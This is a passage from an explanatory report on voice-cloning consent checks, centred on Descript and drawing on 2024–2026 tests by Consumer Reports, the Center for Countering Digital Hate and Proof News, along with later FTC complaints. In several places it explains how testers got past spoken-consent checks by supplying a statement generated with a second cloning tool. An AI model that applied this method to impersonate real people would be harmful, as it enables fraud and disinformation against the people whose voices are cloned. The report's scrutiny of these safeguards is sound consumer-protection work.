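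She may not have read the terms either, and they cover much more than the 63 words she spoke. They permit Descript to add training audio to its research datasets after removing the link to the account. Descript described a narrower practice on its help site in October 2026, saying that its production models used no customer data and that its research models used data only from users who had opted in. The producer, as the account holder, would make that choice.

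The terms forbid users to imitate another person when reading the statement, or to submit anyone's voice without permission. Descript can close an offender's account, and users must cover the company's losses from claims over training audio they submit. Descript limits its own liability to the greater of $10 or what the user has paid for the service. It also states that the terms are not meant to give rights to anyone outside the agreement. If the former colleague did clone the podcaster's voice, she could report him to Descript but would probably have to base any lawsuit on privacy or publicity law, because the contract is between him and the company.

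## How the consent check fared in Consumer Reports' study and other tests

On 10 March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, published a study of six companies that sell voice cloning. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* gives the main finding, that four of the companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Descript and one other company had done more.

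### What Consumer Reports tested

Grace Gedye, the policy analyst who wrote the study, approached the services as an ordinary customer would. Researchers took existing recordings of a Consumer Reports staff member and tried to clone the voice with each product. They were in much the same position as the podcaster's former colleague. According to Gradient Flow, they noted what information each company required, what it charged, and whether it had a technical way to verify the speaker's consent. They also read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions.

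| Company | Consent check | Account details | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Payment, at least | $5 | Cloned from existing audio |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name and email | Free | Cloned from existing audio |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name and email | Free | Cloned from existing audio |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name and email | Free | Cloned from existing audio |
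| Resemble AI | Live recording for the first clone | Payment, at least | $1 | Researchers passed the check, but the clone was not "compelling" |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement, also used as the voice sample | Name and email | Free | Existing audio was not enough |

The prices come from NBC News's report on the study, which NBC Miami carried, and the account details come from Claburn's coverage of the study in The Register.

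ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it had other protections. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists customer screening, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and a verification step called a voice CAPTCHA. But an ElevenLabs spokesperson had told Proof News in 2024 that the voice CAPTCHA was part of the professional version, which then cost $99 a month, while Consumer Reports paid $5 for its clone.

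Descript required more from the speaker than the four companies that used a tick-box, but no more from the customer. If someone misused a clone, Descript might have only false account details to trace them by.

A consent statement generated with other software could also pass Descript's check. Consumer Reports probably noted this weakness without testing it. IT Brew writes that the researchers "noted" it at Descript, but describes how they got past Resemble AI's check. BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*, however, says the researchers found ways past both. Two other groups had already exploited the weakness in 2024, so it was real whether or not Consumer Reports tested it.

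### Four weak products or five

Consumer Reports counted four weak products, while NBC counted five in its report on the same study because it included Resemble AI. Consumer Reports left Resemble AI out because the company had taken a technical step to make unauthorised cloning harder. NBC included it because users could easily get around that step, as Consumer Reports' own researchers had done.

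NBC left Descript out of the five companies it counted and called Descript's consent check "somewhat effective". That is fair, though a stricter count would include all six companies, since Proof News had got past Descript's check the year before. In *4 Out of 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Fail to Protect*, Ticong (2025) more generously credited both Descript and Resemble AI with "meaningful safeguards". Consumer Reports was more modest about these safeguards in the study, writing that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

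### The limits of the study

Consumer Reports studied a small sample of six companies, which it chose to represent different approaches rather than to survey the market. Some of its information about data handling came from the companies themselves, and Speechify was among those that didn't answer. Some companies that did answer described practices that protected customers' data better than their written policies required, so customers would have to rely on assurances that the policies did not back up.

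Using one staff member's voice, researchers could learn what each product asked for and whether a clone was possible, but they could not estimate how often a check would stop an impostor or reject a genuine speaker.

The study also could not measure how much fraud the products cause. Claburn notes that the US Federal Trade Commission received more than 850,000 reports of impostor scams in 2023. About a fifth involved losses, totaling $2.7 billion. These figures cover every kind of impostor, including people who lie on the phone without disguising their voice, and nobody knows what share used a cloned voice.

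Consumer Reports also collected accounts from hundreds of people who had received impersonation calls. Such calls can be very effective. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, nearly wired money after a caller posing as his son said in tears that he was in jail. But victims usually can't tell which program produced the voice, or whether any program did, so these accounts are better evidence of the danger than of any one company's role in it.

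### Politicians' voices, May 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online disinformation, had tested Descript ten months earlier and got a much worse result. It chose six popular tools based on web traffic and tried to make each one produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight American, British and European politicians, for a total of 40 attempts per tool. In one statement the politician admitted misusing campaign funds, and in another the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats.

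Researchers made a sample of about two minutes from one public video of each politician. If a tool required a set statement, they supplied a generated one. They counted a "safety failure" if the tool produced a clip that at least two researchers agreed could mislead people.

| Tool | Safeguard | Convincing | Unconvincing | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | None that stopped a test | 40 | 0 | 0 |
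| Speechify | None that stopped a test | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Set statement | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | Set statement | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | Set statement | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | Block on some politicians' voices | 14 | 1 | 25 |

Descript's 34 convincing clips show that its check did not stop a determined user who had a second cloning tool. Descript also produced the other six clips, but they sounded wrong, so they don't count as successes for the check. The same is true of Veed's 13 unconvincing clips. The three tools with a set statement each produced between 27 and 38 convincing clips. None of them blocked anything, so the differences reflect how well each tool copied a voice.

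The 85% failure rate (34 out of 40) is only a rough estimate. The five statements by each politician presumably came from the same clone, so one poor clone could spoil several clips. That makes the test closer to eight independent trials than to 40. The researchers also judged the clips themselves, knowing they were fake.

ElevenLabs did best in this test, yet Consumer Reports later put it among the four companies with weak safeguards. It blocked 25 clips, which were all five statements for each of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. For the three European Union politicians, it made 14 convincing clips out of 15, almost as many as the tools with no effective safeguard.

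The two studies therefore measured different kinds of protection. A list of blocked voices protects the famous people the company has put on it, even against someone with a second tool. Requiring a spoken statement protects anyone from an impostor who has only old recordings. The podcaster is unlikely to be on ElevenLabs' list, so Descript's check would protect her better.

### Does a second clone matter?

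Proof News tested eight cloning services in June 2024 and got past the consent checks at Descript and Veed, a video editor with a similar requirement. Veed's co-founder Sabba Keynejad called the test "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone able to generate the consent statement must already have a clone of the voice and would gain nothing by cloning it again on a service with stricter rules.

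Keynejad is mostly right about telephone scams. A caller pretending to be someone's son needs only one convincing voice clone, and the first tool has already produced it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's results suggest that a second clone may be worse, since the only two tools with perfect records did not require a generated statement. That evidence is weak because the tools also differed in other ways.

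But his argument depends on the first clone being able to do everything the second could. The free services that Proof News tried had limits. Speechify generated at most 1,000 characters at a time, Lovo gave free users lower-quality speech, and PlayHT deleted a cloned voice after an hour. Someone with a clone on one of these services might still want a better or longer-lasting one elsewhere.

Descript's free version would not have helped an impostor much. Proof News found that it still had a limited vocabulary and replaced any word outside it with gibberish. An impostor who wanted to use the surnames and street names that make a lie believable would have had to pay, and a payment is easier to trace than an email address.

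A better reason to want a second clone is that Descript is editing software. Suppose the former colleague wants to make the podcaster appear to admit something in an interview she really gave. A separate text-to-speech program would generate the words, but he would still have to fit them into the recording convincingly. Descript is built to do that for an authorised speaker. A forged consent statement would also give him a recording in which she appears to agree to the cloning, and he could show it to a client or an employer.

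So Keynejad's objection holds for the most common fraud but not for some others. It also implies that if impostors can use a rival that only requires them to tick a box, a consent check at Descript or Veed keeps them off those two services but doesn't prevent much fraud overall. Keynejad partly accepted this when he asked other companies to add their own safeguards.

### What Consumer Reports recommended

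Several of Consumer Reports' recommendations would apply to Descript as well as to the four weaker companies. Besides unique consent statements, it recommended collecting customers' credit card details so that investigators could trace a fraudulent clip to whoever made it. Descript offered cloning on free accounts.

Other proposals would help even if an impostor passed the consent check. Companies would watermark generated audio (add a hidden signal that software can detect) and provide tools for recognising it. They would also block phrases typical of scams and prevent users from cloning influential public figures. However, a filter for scam phrases would do little about a forged remark in an interview.

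The most demanding proposal, as JikGuard points out, was for companies to supervise cloning instead of letting customers do it themselves. Respeecher, one of the services in the Proof News test, already worked this way. Customers had to explain whose voice they wanted and why, and both sides signed an agreement. This process suits a film studio, but a podcaster correcting a misspoken year would probably find it quicker to record the line again.

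Open-source cloning software limits what consent checks can achieve, because people can run it on their own computers without a company in between. Gedye acknowledged this to Claburn but still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. Her position is reasonable if many scammers prefer a cheap website to software they must install and run themselves, but the study did not test whether they do.

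### The argument from consumer law

Gedye also told Claburn there was "a good argument" that some of the products violated Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, along with various state laws. Her evidence included marketing in which PlayHT had listed "pranks" among the uses for its voices and Speechify had suggested prank phone calls.

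In 2024 the FTC completed a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, then proposed extending it to individuals, but that proposal stalled. Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025), a petition that accompanied the study, pointed out that no federal law specifically prohibited making an AI fake of someone's voice without consent.

Consumer Reports took the study to a Senate subcommittee in May 2025. It says it testified that two of the most basic precautions are having users read a consent script and collecting information that identifies customers. Descript had taken the first and largely neglected the second. In August, Consumer Reports delivered its petition to the FTC. According to its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, the petition asked the agency to use Section 5 to investigate companies whose products facilitate voice-cloning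 scams and to resume work on the rule about individuals.

On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, announced that it had filed a complaint about Speechify with the FTC and state attorneys general. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, sets out the legal argument in detail. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it meets three conditions:

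- It causes substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The second condition is the easiest to meet in a cloning case, because a person whose voice someone else clones may never have heard of the company and so has no settings to change or account to close. The third is more open to dispute, because cloning has many legitimate uses and stricter checks would burden honest customers. The complaint argues that better verification is affordable, and suggests having the voice's owner confirm live or verify the request from her own account. Verifying from their own accounts would suit Descript's remote guests, who currently depend on the producer's account.

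The complaint cites Consumer Reports' study to argue that Speechify had known since March 2025 that a ticked box was inadequate. By 2026 Speechify also showed users a script to read aloud, but the federation's testers found that it accepted recordings that did not match the script. When the testers then had the cloned voices read well-known scam messages, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, Speechify gave no warning.

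According to the complaint, a script that nobody checks is deceptive as well as useless, because customers will assume it protects people. Descript is in a better position, since it was at least checking the words by 2024. But similar reasoning might apply to its promise that customers can create only voices "authorized by the voice's owner", because the 2024 tests showed that they could create others.

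Speechify might defend itself with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The advocacy group behind the complaint argues that Speechify does more than host the audio because it generates it. The complaint concerns only one company, and a regulator or court would still have to accept the group's reasoning.

Descript did not immediately respond to The Register's request for comment on the 2025 study, and it seems not to have responded publicly since. No outside group appears to have published a retest of Descript's consent check, so the latest known attempts to get past it date from May and June 2024.
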